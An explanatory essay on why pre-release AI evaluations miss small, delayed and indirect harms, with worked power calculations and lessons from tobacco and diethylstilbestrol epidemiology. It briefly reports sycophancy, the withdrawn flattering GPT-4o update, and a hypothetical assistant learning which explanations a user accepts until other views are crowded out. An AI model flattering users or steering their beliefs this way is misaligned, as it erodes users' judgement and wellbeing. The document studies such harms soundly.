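# Detecting small, delayed and indirect harms of AI systems before release

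## Small, delayed and indirect harms, and how AI products are tested before release

Companies that build AI chatbots test each new model before they release it to the public. These tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, are good at finding replies that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for making a weapon. But some harms involve no such reply. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a college student who uses a chatbot as a companion and talks to it every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety tests, but the student's way of making decisions slowly changes, and the student becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

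The student is a hypothetical example. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. At that scale, even a slight or uncommon version of the student's problem would affect many people, and a developer would want to know about it before release.

### Small, delayed, indirect

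A short test can miss a harm that is small, delayed or indirect. People often conflate these properties. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), for instance, separates first-order effects of AI (the immediate outputs of a system) from second-order effects (the long-term outcomes of its use), and discusses indirect effects under the second heading. That works as shorthand, but an effect can be both indirect and immediate, as when a manager reads a biased summary of a job application and rejects the applicant a minute later. The distinction matters for test design because detecting a small harm takes more participants, detecting a delayed one takes more time, and detecting an indirect one takes measurements of something other than the product and its user.

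"Small" itself covers two situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot leads its users to spend ten minutes less per week with friends, on average. Hardly anyone would notice. Across 500 million users the loss comes to about 83 million hours a week. The same average could also arise if 1% of users lost almost 17 hours a week each and the other 99% lost nothing, which looks a good deal worse. For a real example of a rare pattern, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. A test with 1,000 users would include one or two such people; a service with 500 million would have 750,000. (Attachment is not an injury in itself, and the percentage leaves open whether the chatbot produced it.)

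A delayed harm appears only some time after people begin to use a product. Epidemiologists call this interval latency. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes hospital staff who had begun planning radiation treatment with an AI system called RadPlan. About six months in, their worries about losing their skills became concrete. One dosimetrist, a specialist who plans radiation doses, warned that if the system went down for a week, things would collapse "before we remember how to stand on our own." These are staff accounts, and not everyone reported the same decline. A one-week trial would probably have missed any such decline, because staff would still have been able to do the job well without RadPlan.

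AI products can harm people indirectly through a mediator, another person or an institution. A mediator is something the product changes that then causes the harm. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and so delays seeing a professional. In their example of harm through another person, an employer trusts a biased model's judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The rejected applicant may never have used the product, so a survey of its users would miss the harm. An organisation that repeatedly relies on similar AI recommendations can also entrench a bias that isn't visible in any single decision.

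A harm can have more than one of these properties. In the radiation clinic, a patient would suffer only when the software failed and the staff could no longer step in, which makes the harm both delayed and indirect.

### What it means for a product to cause a harm

The college student might have changed anyway. People fall out with friends and lose confidence in their own judgement without any help from a chatbot. To say that the chatbot caused the change is to say that things would have gone differently without it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* puts this definition into symbols. Let $Y_{i,t}$ be the outcome for person $i$ with the product, and $Y_{i,c}$ the outcome for the same person at the same time without it. The product has an effect on that person if the two differ, and one natural measure of its size is

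$$Y_{i,t} - Y_{i,c}.$$

If the student would score 6 on a loneliness scale with the chatbot and 5 without it, the chatbot's effect is one point. For a yes-or-no outcome such as depression, the average effect in a population is the share of people who would be depressed if everyone used the product minus the share who would be depressed if no one did, or $P(Y_t = 1) - P(Y_c = 1)$.

An AI system's effect on a person is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, but only one of these outcomes can be observed. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* illustrates this with hospital readmissions, where nobody can observe the same patients both with and without a health programme. Developers also need to specify what "without it" means. Without a chatbot, a student might have talked to friends, watched videos alone or used a rival chatbot,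 and the effect could be different in each case. A developer who replaces an old model with a new one will naturally compare the two, but that comparison can show no difference even if both models do harm.

Comparing users with non-users is an unreliable way to estimate how users would have fared without a product, because the two groups may already differ. Imagine a town of 5,000 people in which a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. A thousand residents are newcomers, and 40% of them are lonely, compared with 10% of everyone else. Newcomers are also more likely to use the chatbot daily (60%, compared with 15% of the others). As a result, 300 of the 1,200 daily users are lonely (25%), compared with 500 of the 3,800 remaining residents (13%). Daily users are almost twice as likely to be lonely only because a larger share of them are newcomers.

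This is confounding, in which a shared cause of the exposure and the outcome, here a recent move, creates a misleading association between them. A researcher who knows about the move can compare newcomers with other newcomers, but that only deals with causes someone has thought of and measured. The outcome can also affect the exposure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

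Now suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each of the 5,000 residents and gives the chatbot only to those who get heads. The toss has nothing to do with who moved recently, so each group will contain about 500 newcomers and 2,000 others. About 16% of each group will then be lonely, and the false association disappears. The great advantage of a randomized trial over any statistical adjustment is that it also removes false associations produced by shared causes nobody suspected.

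Random assignment still leaves some chance imbalance between the groups, which shrinks as they grow. *Turtles all the way down* describes an ideal experiment in which participants also don't know which group they are in, none drop out and all comply. People can hardly avoid knowing whether they have a chatbot, though they may not know which version they have. Random assignment also prevents confounding only when comparing the groups it created. If participants choose how many hours to spend with the chatbot, a comparison of heavy users with light ones can still be confounded.

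### The usual tests

SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a statement from a conference on AI in Singapore, warns of "creeping harms" such as a gradual increase in loneliness. It says that technical tests cannot measure how far a harm has risen above its level before the AI system was introduced, or attribute the rise correctly.

The tests that developers do run are fairly well documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, lists the checks that a new version of ChatGPT goes through. These checks fall into four types.

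| Test | What it observes | Period | Output or person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Replies to prepared prompts and conversations, often with another model as grader | One reply or one conversation | Output |
| Expert testing | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk to it | The testers' sessions before launch | Output, through a tester's judgement |
| Red teaming | Whether people or programs that attack the model can draw harmful behaviour out of it | One attack, sometimes over many exchanges | Output |
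| Small user comparison (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users who get the new version | The length of the trial, which OpenAI's account does not give | The person's reactions, not their welfare |

Automated tests now cover problems that sound much like the student's case. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, and by November it was running both as part of its regular safety review before release. The emotional reliance test measures how often the model avoids content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment forbid, as judged by a language model. It does not measure how much people rely on the chatbot, as its name might suggest. A model could score perfectly and still have users who come to depend on it, or break the rules now and then without making anyone dependent. Only a study of people can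 establish how closely the score tracks dependence.

The same is true of the more recent versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, and conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Those conversations are an improvement on grading isolated replies. But the primary measure for the main safety benchmarks is still the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. The scores also don't show how common a problem is in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately built the benchmarks from cases that its existing models handled poorly. Anthropic's September 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model likewise assessed how the model handled requests, in both single messages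 and longer exchanges, with user wellbeing among the topics.

The A/B test comes closest to the experiment with the coin. In its standard form, the developer splits users at random between two versions, which deals with confounding. The difficulty is with the outcomes measured. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot may well rate it highly and use it more, so this harm could look like success.

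Developers' published reports also focus on the model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued at release, looking for seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. They found the reporting sparse and often superficial. Developers can often assess all seven topics without knowing how people will use the model. The review excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because they depend on deployment.

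### Harms that come from sustained use

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that tests like these cannot fully capture "interaction harms", their term for gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated use. A slight bias that hardly matters in one reply can skew a manager's hiring decisions over many replies, and warmth that is harmless in one exchange can lead to unhealthy attachment over time. Some model behaviours, such as expressing human-like desires, sometimes appear only after several exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues also object that standard test prompts are written as if all users were the same, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to each user. Their most basic objection concerns validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A grader can establish that a reply contains manipulative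 language, but not whether the language changed anyone's decision, because the test doesn't observe the people who would read it.

The complaint about time is weaker than it was in 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic now both test longer conversations, but it still partly holds. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), most existing benchmarks still use single exchanges, and even those that aim at human outcomes often score isolated responses. A long conversation also differs from repeated use over many sessions. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) contrast a user who refers to depressive thoughts in one session with a user whose references form a trend across many, a difference that can't be detected by reading any single session.

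Lengthening the transcript does not answer the objection about validity, because the test still examines only a transcript. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a solution that would not require human trials for every release. Once an experiment with people has shown that a certain model behaviour leads to a certain outcome, developers can use a cheap automated test for the behaviour instead of measuring the outcome. Their argument about what the tests can detect is hard to fault, but they do not count the harms that the tests missed.

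Li and colleagues extend this argument by defining accumulative AI risk, a neglected risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a user's interactions with AI. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and supply more of them, until the person finds other readings hard to consider. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. They acknowledge that much of this is conjecture. Research on social media can help identify which mechanisms to look for, but it does not prove that chatbots have the same effects.

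They also warn that a change in a user is not in itself a harm. People ask for advice because they want to change something, and a good assistant may leave them more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues cite studies of AI companions in which users felt less lonely just after sessions across a week of use. If a year-long study found that the student consulted friends less often than before, that might be a loss, or the student might have become better at settling small matters alone. To call it a harm, researchers have to say which outcome counts as adverse and why, and then show that the chatbot contributed to it. They should do the first step before they see the data, since almost any long study will find some change that looks harmful in hindsight.

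Studies that follow people for months are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues respond that the evidence required should depend on the product's role, so a tool that does one isolated task should need far less than a persistent personal adviser. This is sensible, but a general-purpose chatbot can serve as both, and its developer doesn't fully control how people use it. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work.

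## How many people and how much time a test needs

To find out whether a new chatbot makes people lonelier, a developer could run the coin-toss experiment before release, with a loneliness questionnaire at the end instead of thumbs-up ratings. The number of people it recruits and the length of time it follows them largely determine which harms the experiment can detect. Both can be surprisingly large for small or delayed harms.

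### Average differences

Even if the chatbot does nothing, chance will leave a gap between the two groups' average scores. The typical size of this gap is its standard error. It equals $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the standard deviation (SD) of the scores, where $n$ is the number of people in each group and the SD measures how widely people's scores differ. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means the gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

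If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would clear that bar only half the time, since chance pushes it down as often as up. Most researchers aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting an effect that exists. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. If $d$ is the effect size (the difference between the two averages divided by the SD), then $d$ must equal $2.8\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives

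$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}.$$

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the same derivation. In *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, Lehr (1992) urged statisticians to memorise the result for meetings without a computer.

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD), which psychologists traditionally call small, takes about 390 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 per group and one of 0.02 SD about 39,000.

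Experiments with chatbots are usually designed to detect much larger effects. *Mind the Style* (2026), which tested how a chatbot's communication style affects its users, reports that detecting an effect of 0.30 SD requires 170 to 180 people per condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD in fields without their own benchmarks. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language model that helps people change their behaviour, had 54 participants and could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.78 SD between conditions.

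Such sizes can be reasonable for a study of trust or satisfaction. But with 175 people per group, a trial would detect a true effect of 0.05 SD only about 7.5% of the time, which is hardly better than the 5% it would score if there were no effect at all. Nor is a null result from a larger trial very reassuring. If 390 people per group show no difference whatsoever, the 95% confidence interval still runs from −0.14 to +0.14 SD. (A developer can decide beforehand how much harm a study must rule out, a limit that statisticians call a non-inferiority margin.)

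### Rare events

Lehr's formula also works for events that either happen or don't. The variance is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average of the two groups' rates. Take a psychiatric emergency that happens to 0.10% of people without a chatbot and 0.12% with it. The calculation is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 0.0011 \times 0.9989}{0.0002^2} \approx 430{,}000$$

people per group. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 100,000 additional emergencies. If the developer can recruit a high-risk group in which both rates are ten times higher, 1.0% and 1.2%, it needs about 43,000 per group.

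Drug regulators face the same problem. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013), Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 117,697 patients per group to detect a doubling of an event that affects 1 in 5,000. They estimate that a trial would need about 30,000 patients per group to detect the 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack that an analysis of earlier trials linked to the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Yet half of the ordinary new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010 had been given to at most 1,708 people across all their trials.

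Small tests often find no cases of harm, and people can easily read too much into this. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which addresses surgeons who boasted of zero complications, recommends the "rule of three". If none of $n$ people suffers an event, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This is because, if the rate is $p$, the chance that all $n$ people escape is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if 1,000 people try a chatbot and none has a crisis, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 1.5 million people out of 500 million.

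Short tests make this worse. Suppose a developer watches 5,000 users for one week, looking for an event that strikes 1 in 10,000 users a month. It should expect

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.125$$

events. There is an 88% chance that it will see none, although a service with 500 million users would have 50,000 a month. By the rule of three, a week without incident rules out only rates more than 24 times the true one. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the developer would need to watch 120,000 users for a week or 30,000 for a month. And one case would say little about the cause unless the event almost never happens to people who don't use the chatbot.

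### Delay

Exchanging people for time in this way assumes that the event is equally likely in every week of use. If the harm takes six months to appear, a one-month trial will end before the chatbot has harmed anyone. The true difference between the groups will be zero for the whole month, so recruiting more people won't help detect the harm. The trial would report a significant difference 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate, whether it had 100 participants or ten million.

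Some delayed harms build up gradually. A short trial can in principle detect these, but it would need an impractically large number of participants. The table assumes that loneliness rises linearly and is 0.2 SD higher after a year.

| Length of trial | Effect by the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.004 SD | about 1,060,000 |
| 13 weeks | 0.05 SD | about 6,300 |
| 26 weeks | 0.10 SD | about 1,600 |
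| 52 weeks | 0.20 SD | about 390 |

If a harm grows in proportion to time, doubling the length of a test cuts the number of people it needs to a quarter. It's then better to follow a few people for a long time than many people briefly, if the developer can wait. Often it can't, because it will replace the model within a year.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares short experiments with AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Such a study can reveal a mechanism, but not the consequences of eating that way for years. For drugs that treat chronic conditions, an international guideline asks companies to follow at least 100 patients for a year before approval. If none of the 100 suffers a given harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Duijnhoven and colleagues consider 100 patients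 too few and would prefer 1,000 to 1,500 long-term patients.

### Chains of effects

Suppose a chatbot keeps people up late, and the lost sleep lowers their mood. The size of an indirect effect like this is the product of the sizes of its links (Kenny, 2025). If the chatbot reduces sleep by 0.2 standard deviations (SD), and each SD of lost sleep lowers mood by 0.2 SD, mood falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 SD. Detecting the change in sleep takes about 390 people per group, while detecting the change in mood takes about 9,800, or 25 times as many. A third link of the same strength would raise the number to about 245,000 per group.

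Researchers need far fewer people if they test each link separately. In the sleep example, 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the chatbot's effect on sleep, and the study would almost certainly detect the association between sleep and mood too. In Kenny's example, with 100 people and two links of 0.4 each, the chance of detecting the chain is 96%, but the chance of detecting the overall effect, which is the same size, is only 36%.

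Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, explain the drawbacks of testing for a chain. The coin decided who got the chatbot but not who slept badly, so the test has to assume that no shared cause, such as stress, confounds the link between sleep and mood. Loeys and colleagues advise researchers to calculate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result away. They also found that researchers who look for a chain only after failing to find an overall effect can get a false positive rate well above the nominal 5%. Using a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one, requires a similar assumption about the second link.

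Two effects can also cancel each other out. A chatbot might make its users less lonely by comforting them and lonelier by keeping them away from friends, and the net effect could be close to zero. If the comfort faded while they were still cut off from their friends, they would end up lonelier.

### When the comparison group is affected too

The comparison group is a less reliable guide to how people fare without the product when one person's exposure affects another person's outcome, which is called interference.

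Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot to a random half of the residents in a student hall, and each user then skips one in ten of the meetings they would have had with each friend. Two users meet 19% less often, because either of them may cancel. A user and a non-user meet 10% less often, and two non-users meet as often as before. If everyone's friends are split evenly between the groups, users lose 14.5% of their meetings and non-users lose 5%, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. But if the whole hall had the chatbot, everyone would lose 19% of their meetings, twice the difference measured in the trial.

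A trial that compares users with non-users will miss any harm that reaches both groups equally, however serious it is. A larger trial of the same kind would only measure the difference between the groups more precisely. Parikh and colleagues point out that someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by an AI system, or be affected through the people they know. They call this ambient exposure.

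One partial solution is to assign whole halls, classes or teams to the chatbot, so that most friends are in the same group. This requires more students, because people in the same hall resemble each other and 100 of them provide less information than 100 strangers. With 100 students per hall, even a slight resemblance (a correlation of 0.02 between residents' scores) triples the number of students needed.

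People in the comparison group can use a chatbot even if the test doesn't give them one. If 30% of them do, and it affects them as much as it affects the group given one, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of the true effect and the test needs about twice as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what participants actually use, since AI tools are freely available.

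### What makes a test harder or easier

The figure of 16 in the formula assumes a single outcome, but a developer looking for unforeseen harms would want to measure many. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each outcome, such as 1% each for five outcomes. In that case Lehr replaces 16 with 23.5, so the trial needs almost 50% more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the figure to about 27. Stricter thresholds are good practice in most research, but they are awkward in a safety test because a developer that doesn't recruit the extra people will have fewer false alarms but miss more real harms.

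Dropout matters more the longer a trial lasts. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports a pilot with 299 participants, enough to detect a change of 0.16 standard deviations (SD) within people. If 45% of them left, the smallest detectable change would rise to 0.23 SD. A developer can compensate by recruiting more people at the start, but this doesn't help if the people who leave are the ones the chatbot has harmed.

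Noisy questionnaires also increase the number of people a trial needs. If half the variation in a loneliness score is random error, the trial needs twice as many as it would with a perfect measure.

The average can also hide people who react in opposite ways. If a chatbot makes 90% of its users less lonely by 0.05 SD and the other 10% lonelier by 0.45 SD, the average effect is zero, so a test of the average can't detect the harm, however many people take part. If the researchers knew in advance who the 10% were, they could detect the harm with fewer than 80 such people per group. Showing that the chatbot affects them differently from everyone else would take more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed to test such a difference at about four times the sample needed for an overall effect.

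Measuring people's loneliness before the trial starts reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in loneliness after a month comes from how lonely people were to begin with. If the earlier measurements account for half the variation, the trial needs half as many people. The experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) would normally have needed about 930 people per group to have 90% power for an effect of 0.15 SD. The researchers aimed for 500 per group because they assumed that other information about the participants would account for half the variation.

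Recruiting people at high risk also helps, as the psychiatric emergency example showed, though the result may not apply to everyone else. Ethics limits how far researchers can expose vulnerable people to a product suspected of harming them.

Tests of model outputs need far fewer people and much less time than studies of users, partly because a researcher can run the same conversation through two versions of a system but can't observe the same person over the same month both with and without a chatbot. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) used this paired design to test a safety layer for chatbots. The test needed 197 risky conversations per model to detect roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of responses being appropriate.

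### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study usually misses a small effect, and when it does find one, it almost certainly overestimates its size. In the trial with 175 people per group, a difference has to reach 0.21 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, every significant result will be at least four times the true size, and the average one about five times. About one in ten significant results will be in the wrong direction, making a chatbot that increases loneliness appear to reduce it.

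A statistically significant result from a study that is too small can greatly exaggerate an effect or get its direction wrong. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) re-examines a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, but most known influences on the sex ratio amount to about one percentage point or less, and in a study of this size only a difference of at least 6.5 points could be significant. If the true difference were one point, significant estimates would be eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign. If it were a tenth of a point, they would be 77 times too large on average and have the wrong sign almost half the time. With 80% power, the average exaggeration is only 12%, and it becomes serious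 when power falls below about 50%.

This calculation is difficult to use because it requires a guess at the true effect, which is what the study was supposed to find out. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, cites Gelman's remark that he would not use the method in practice and values it mainly as rhetoric. That is a fair criticism of the exaggeration ratio as a routine statistic, but paying attention only to statistically significant results still exaggerates effects.

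For AI products, this could easily mislead people. Several small trials might find nothing, and then one might find an alarming effect. If a larger trial then found an effect a fifth of that size, people could conclude that the concern was overblown, even though the smaller effect might still be worth worrying about.

### Whether small effects matter

Suppose loneliness scores follow a normal distribution, and clinicians regard anyone more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average as severely lonely. That describes about 22,750 people in every million. If a chatbot makes everyone lonelier by 0.05 SD, the number rises by roughly 2,800, to about 25,590. Among 500 million users, about 1.4 million more people would be severely lonely.

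In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) argue that psychologists are too quick to dismiss small effects. Many people take antihistamines, for example, though their effect on sneezing and a runny nose is equivalent to only about 0.22 SD. Funder and Ozer suggest that an effect of about 0.1 SD, though very small for any single event, can have real consequences when repeated many times, provided researchers have estimated it reliably.

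The 1.4 million people in the example may not be much worse off. They were already within 0.05 SD of the threshold, and the chatbot moved them no more than it moved everyone else. If the threshold is just a cutoff on a questionnaire, crossing it hardly changes a person's life. Crossing it matters if the threshold marks a real event, such as dropping out of college or attempting suicide. The harm also depends on whether the shift is uniform. The average would be the same if 5% of users became lonelier by a full SD and the rest didn't change. About 6,800 more people per million would then cross the threshold, and many of them would be noticeably worse off.

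Arguing that a small effect matters because it will be repeated is also risky. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues object that researchers who make this argument tend to mention only what might make an effect grow. A small effect can build up with repetition, spread to other people or reach a large population. But people also get used to things, push back against influence, or return to their usual level of happiness after a disturbance. They looked at 48 papers that had cited a prominent defence of small effects. Of these, 31 used the citation to justify the importance of some effect, and none of the 48 considered an argument against it.

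A small daily effect can add up to very different totals depending on whether it fades. Suppose one day with a chatbot makes a person 0.002 SD lonelier. If nothing faded, the total after a year would be 0.73 SD, which is a large effect. If a tenth of the accumulated loneliness wore off every day, the total would level off at 0.02 SD within a couple of months. A one-day experiment can't distinguish between these two cases. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) continued the debate in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in July.

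A more serious worry is that a tiny measured effect may come from a flaw in the trial rather than from the AI system. A trial with 39,000 people per group can detect a difference of 0.02 SD, but a bias of that size can produce the same result. If the loneliest 1% of one group, who score well over 2 SD above average, stop answering the questionnaire, that group's average loneliness score falls by more than 0.02 SD. Recruiting more people makes this false result look more certain. Random assignment does not prevent it, because people drop out after assignment.

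Some checks can help separate a real effect from this kind of bias. Researchers can look at outcomes that the chatbot could not have changed, such as participants' loneliness scores from before the trial. If the people who completed the trial already differed on those scores, dropout has probably distorted the comparison. Researchers can also randomly assign different amounts of use and see whether harm increases with use, or repeat the study with a design that has different weaknesses. For example, taking health outcomes from medical records should remove a bias caused by missing questionnaires but still show a real effect.

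To judge whether a real effect matters, researchers need to know how the harm is distributed among users, whether it leads to consequences that people care about, and whether it grows or fades over months of use. Estimating the average effect more precisely won't settle these questions. Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a small effect is important, or unimportant, to say which of these mechanisms they are relying on, so that other researchers can test the claim. The same standard should apply to a developer who dismisses an effect of 0.05 SD on the grounds that users will get used to it.

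## How epidemiology established that drugs and tobacco cause harm

Epidemiologists have uncovered harms that no trial of a realistic size would have detected in time. Smoking takes decades to cause lung cancer. The drug diethylstilbestrol caused cancer in women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In both cases, researchers found the link by studying people who were already ill and asking about past exposures. This takes far fewer people than following a healthy group until some fall ill.

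### Smoking and lung cancer

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected air pollution or tobacco. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) investigated the cause with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and similar age who was in hospital for something other than cancer.

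Almost all the men smoked. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 male controls. A case-control study can't measure the risk of a disease directly, because the researchers decide how many sick people to include. It can measure the odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare:

$$\frac{647 \times 27}{2 \times 622} \approx 14.$$

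This estimate is shaky because it depends on two men. The comparison among male smokers is more reliable, and it shows that 26% of those with cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

The design saved a lot of time. In a later study, about 249 of every 100,000 male cigarette smokers died of lung cancer each year. At that rate, researchers would have to follow 26,000 smokers for ten years to see 647 deaths, whereas Doll and Hill found their patients in about a year and a half.

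Studies that look backwards are vulnerable to bias. Doll and Hill's interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer, and they might have questioned those patients harder. To check for this, Doll and Hill looked at 209 people whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had affected the answers, these people would have been recorded as heavy smokers, but their recorded habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

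Doll and Hill also considered reverse causation, the possibility that the disease led to the smoking. They ruled it out because the patients had taken up smoking before they had any symptoms. They could not think of a common cause that would make people smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't, an awkward result that Doll and Hill reported but did not explain.

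They next ran a cohort study, in which researchers record people's exposures and then track who falls ill. According to *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)*, they sent questionnaires to 59,600 doctors and received 41,024 replies. They chose doctors partly because doctors had to keep their details on the medical register up to date, which made them easy to trace. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) gives the results for 34,439 men after 50 years.

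| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| 15–24 cigarettes a day | 233.8 | 13.8 |
| 25 or more cigarettes a day | 415.2 | 24.6 |

Even among the heaviest smokers, fewer than 1 in 200 died of lung cancer in an average year.

The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 with a simple piece of algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by $k$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers carry the gene, the relative risk for smokers will be

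$$\frac{1 + p_1(k-1)}{1 + p_0(k-1)},$$

which is always less than $p_1/p_0$, however large $k$ is. So if smokers have ten times the risk, the gene must be more than ten times as common among them. In a passage quoted in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Cornfield and colleagues remark that "no such agent has been found or suggested."

In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* puts the combined odds ratio at 5.43 across the 25 case-control studies, and the death rate among smokers at 10.8 times that of non-smokers across the seven cohorts. The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no increase in deaths. The company had compared its workers with the general population, but employed people tend to be healthier than average. It also had no record of which workers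 smoked.

No experiment ever randomly assigned people to decades of smoking. The closest substitute came when many of the British doctors stopped smoking. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, found that lung cancer then became relatively less common among the doctors, while other cancers did not.

### Diethylstilbestrol

From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women in the hope of preventing miscarriages. A placebo-controlled trial published in 1953, in which about 840 women took the drug, found that it didn't work. The trial could not have shown that the drug also caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. Researchers later estimated that about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer. The women who took the drug in the trial would have had roughly 420 daughters, so about 0.4 cancers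 would be expected among them, appearing about two decades after the trial ended.

In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston treated eight women aged 15 to 22 for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer previously almost unknown at that age. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer were the first to connect it to the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). They matched each patient with four women born in the same hospital within a few days of her, and interviewed all the mothers. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 other mothers.

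In seven of the groups of five, exactly one mother had taken the drug, and each time she was the patient's mother. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be $(1/5)^7$, or 1 in 78,125. Confounding was a more serious worry than chance, because women took DES after having trouble with pregnancy. Six of the eight patients' mothers had lost an earlier pregnancy, compared with 5 of the 32 others. DES was the better predictor, but eight patients are too few to fully separate the two explanations. US regulators advised doctors later that year to stop giving DES to pregnant women, without waiting for a larger study. Studies that followed thousands of exposed daughters have since confirmed the link.

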